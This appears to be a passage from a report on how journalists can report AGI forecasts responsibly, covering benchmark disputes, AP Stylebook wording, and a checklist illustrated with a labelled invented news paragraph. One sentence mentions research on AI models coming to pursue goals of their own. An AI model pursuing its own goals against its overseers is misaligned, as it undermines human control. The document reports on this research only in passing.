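These people disagree about when AGI will arrive, but agreeing on a date would not settle their dispute. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 has a reason to support a pause if they believe China would honour an agreement, and a reason to go faster if they think China would cheat. *AI 2027* left the choice open. It described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gave it two endings, one in which AI development slows down and another in which the race continues.

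Hatz and colleagues similarly found that Democratic and Republican local officials gave much the same answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but that Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate it. If that is also true in Congress, a news story that persuaded both parties to expect AGI sooner might not bring them any closer to agreeing on what to do about it.

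## How can a journalist report a claim about AGI well?

Journalists can find plenty of published advice on covering AGI, but the people giving it disagree about how seriously to take the subject. In an article for Nieman Lab, a site about the news industry, Hashim urges reporters to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt. He also wants them to cover AI much more and to investigate what a world with AGI would be like, including how police and armed forces might use it.

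Another Nieman Lab essay, *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI*, is about the opposite mistake of believing too readily. It predicted that within a year an executive would announce AGI in front of a screen full of test scores, and that the news media would not be ready. Greg Brockman did much the same at OpenAI's press briefing in September 2026, where he highlighted Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

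The essay advised journalists to examine such tests and explain them to readers. Information Age did so four days after the briefing. It quoted the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who said the test measures only one part of intelligence. Scores also depend on how a company runs a test. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one.

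In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, a third Nieman Lab essay, Kaiser objects to the word "AI" itself. He tracked American coverage from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists usually wrote "AI" rather than "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence". He thinks the broad term makes readers picture the machines they know from films, and that reporters should say which kind of AI they mean.

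Kaiser's count shows that reporters used the vague word, but not that it misled anyone or that longer terms would help. His remedy has also become harder to apply. He assumed that generative AI was not AGI, but Brockman and Blaise Agüera y Arcas now use "AGI" for generative models, so a reporter who contrasts the two terms takes a side. A reporter can avoid this by naming the product, such as GPT-6 Astra.

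### Where the advice conflicts

Several people disagree with Hashim about how much attention AGI deserves. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that a healthy press should focus on what is possible now rather than on hypothetical futures. The writer Max Read told Columbia Journalism Review he was unsure whether, in fifty or a hundred years, AI would look like the most important story of our time, though he didn't blame anyone for betting that it would. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that nobody can act on a company's announcement of AGI, because AGI would not suddenly change what AI can do or its effects. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it.

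Warzel's rule is risky, because newspapers that described only the AI of early 2022 did little to prepare readers for the next year. The other objections are good reasons to ask what a speaker means by AGI and what the system can do, but they don't show that a particular forecast is wrong. An editor who runs a forecast will need to check it whichever side is right.

Advisers also disagree about whose motives to question. *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a 2023 guide in Columbia Journalism Review, tells reporters to be sceptical of companies and to consult experts outside the technology industry. For a claim about mental health care, that means consulting someone who knows how therapy works. In a masterclass for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the journalist Karen Hao advises reporters to question companies' claims that AI is inevitable.

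Nirit Weiss-Blatt is more concerned about the people who warn of catastrophe. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she says reporters should ask who these people are, which ideas shaped their warnings and who pays for their work. She complains that reporters rarely mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, or the billionaires who have funded its work on AI risk. Torres, a former member of these circles and a former friend of Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a similar complaint in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026).

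Reporters can ask the same questions of executives and of people who warn about AI. The answers help readers judge a speaker's motives, but a forecast from someone funded by a rich donor can still be right. The questions also apply to people who train journalists. FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a one-day workshop that this AI safety organisation ran with Tarbell, where Hashim works. Helen Toner explained why experts' timelines differ, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI presented work on how AI models come to pursue goals of their own. Reporters could learn a lot from such a workshop, but they might later have to quote some of the speakers.

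In September 2026 the Associated Press told journalists in its Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects objections from people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said people often use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, argued that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Prize Problems on their own.

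All three work for companies that benefit when AI sounds impressive, but their objections have some merit. People who argue about AGI often disagree about whether machines understand anything, so a reporter who follows the AP's statement has partly taken a side before interviewing anyone.

The AP's practical advice is more useful. It tells journalists to describe what a system does and how well it does it, and to name its makers and the people it might affect, as Anika Collier Navaroli reports in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. Instead of "Astra understands contracts", a reporter could write "In a video from OpenAI, Astra formatted a legal contract". Bender and Inie (2026) admit in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* that such wording can be longer and a little clunky.

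Journalism has no common policy on these questions. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014, and The Objective expects AI to be on the agenda (*Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*, 2026).

### Seven questions to answer in print

Reporters can use much of this advice without deciding whether AGI is near. For any forecast, they can try to answer seven questions.

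| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which definition of AGI? | Ask the speaker, then compare the answer with the company's published definition |
| What probability, and by when? | Ask the speaker, and tell readers if they won't give one |
| What does the speaker gain? | Funding rounds, products, donors, books and campaigns |
| What can the speaker see that others cannot? | Ask which unpublished results support the forecast and whether any outsider has checked them |
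| How did the speaker's earlier forecasts turn out? | Old interviews, including the definition used at the time |
| Where does surveyed opinion lie? | A survey that asked for a date and used a similar definition |
| When did the speaker make the forecast? | The original interview or paper, and any later revision |

Sceptics should get the same questions. In this invented news paragraph of 60 words, neither speaker has answered them:

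> Artificial general intelligence will arrive within two years, the head of AI company Corvane said on Tuesday, predicting that machines would soon outthink the smartest humans. "Everything is about to change," Laura Venn told investors in London. But experts dismissed the claim. "This is marketing," said Peter Oduya, a computer science professor, who said human-level AI remained a distant dream.

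After a few more questions to both people and a search of old interviews, the reporter could write this instead, in about 120 words:

> Laura Venn, head of the AI company Corvane, said on 1 December that artificial general intelligence had a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. She means AI that does nearly any desk job as well as a strong professional. Venn cited an unreleased model that outsiders cannot test. Corvane is raising $5 billion. Peter Oduya, a computer science professor who has seen only public models, called the forecast marketing and put the chance at 10%, because today's systems lose track of months-long projects. In 2023 Venn predicted AGI by 2025, and Oduya expected no AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad before 2030. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for a similar milestone, assuming it comes this century.

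"Outthink the smartest humans" is a vague definition. Readers of the new version know that Venn means desk work done at the level of a strong professional rather than a genius.

**Probability and deadline.** The original began with "will arrive", although Venn sees a 40% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2028. The revised version replaces Oduya's "distant dream" with his estimate of 10%, so readers can see that he strongly disagrees with Venn but doesn't rule it out.

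**Interest.** Oduya's accusation of marketing remains, but readers now know about the $5 billion and can judge the accusation for themselves. He also gives a technical reason for his doubts, and that reason would matter even if Corvane needed no money.

**Private evidence.** Readers of the new version learn that Venn may have evidence Oduya doesn't, and that nobody outside the company can check it.

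In earlier forecasts, Venn expected AGI too soon, and Oduya expected progress to come later than it did. Mentioning only her mistake would have made him look like the better forecaster. One mistake each is still weak evidence of forecasting skill, so a longer article should include more of their predictions.

"Experts dismissed the claim" was based on one professor's opinion. The survey figure is real and comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose definition of AGI is close to Venn's. If her definition had covered every job, including plumbing, the reporter would have needed a different survey. The words "if it comes this century" summarize the panel's condition.

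**Date of the forecast.** A reader who finds the article in 2028 can't easily tell which dates "Tuesday" and "within two years" refer to, so the new version gives them. It also includes the survey's date, because the experts answered before that autumn's mathematical results.

### What experiments support

Of these changes, telling readers where expert opinion lies has the best experimental support, though mostly from studies of climate change. Experts' answers moved by decades when researchers changed the question, which is a strong reason to print the definition of AGI, although readers may ignore it.

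Giving an exact year may not affect readers much, since the Americans in Menon and Zhang's experiment hardly changed their expectations whether the forecast they read said 2026 or 2060. The main reason to give the year is that people can check the forecast later.

The advice about interests, private evidence and earlier forecasts rests on judgement. It could backfire if readers learn that everyone has an interest and decide to believe no one. The 2023 guide is based on its writers' experience of investigating AI, and Hashim relied on a comparison with climate coverage.

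### What it costs

The rewritten paragraph is twice as long as the original, and the reporter had to cut "Everything is about to change" to make room. In a very short item, the definition and the probability are probably the most important to keep, because the forecast has no clear meaning without them. The chief executive's commercial interest is safer to leave out, since most readers can guess it.

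Deadlines are harder to deal with. Fried published her article on Astra on launch day. She quoted only people from OpenAI and did not define AGI, though she did warn that Astra's performance in real work remained to be seen. Information Age had time to compare Brockman's claim with OpenAI's own definitions. It also quoted Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who asked which humans a "generally smarter" system would have to beat, and at what. Newsrooms could do some of this work in advance by keeping a file of definitions, recent surveys and the main executives' past forecasts.

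Reporters often don't write their own headlines. Three articles about Astra from the same day show how much the wording can vary:

- Fried: "'Welcome to the AGI era,' OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts"
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*: "Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived"
- Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*: "one of its founders thinks AGI is here"

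Horne explained that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal opinion, so "one of its founders thinks" is the most accurate of the three. Fried's article also made clear that the opinion was Brockman's own, but its headline attributed the words to OpenAI.

Editors have a commercial reason to prefer dramatic headlines. According to Freethink, a Guardian journalist said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases. A reporter can at least suggest a less dramatic headline, such as "Corvane chief sees 60% chance of AI matching office professionals by 2028".

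Companies also choose whom to invite to briefings, and a reporter who lists an executive's failed predictions may worry about not being invited again. Surveys and old interviews are public, so a reporter can do much of the checking without the company's cooperation. Finding sceptical scholars, or workers whom companies have exploited, takes more effort, as the linguist Emily Bender told Columbia Journalism Review.

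Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that AI coverage mostly lacks follow-up, because newsrooms have moved on by the time anyone knows whether a product worked. A forecast with a definition and a deadline is easier to follow up. Corvane's reporter could put 31 December 2028 in the newsroom diary, and on that date check whether AI can do nearly any desk job as well as a strong professional and call Venn and Oduya again.
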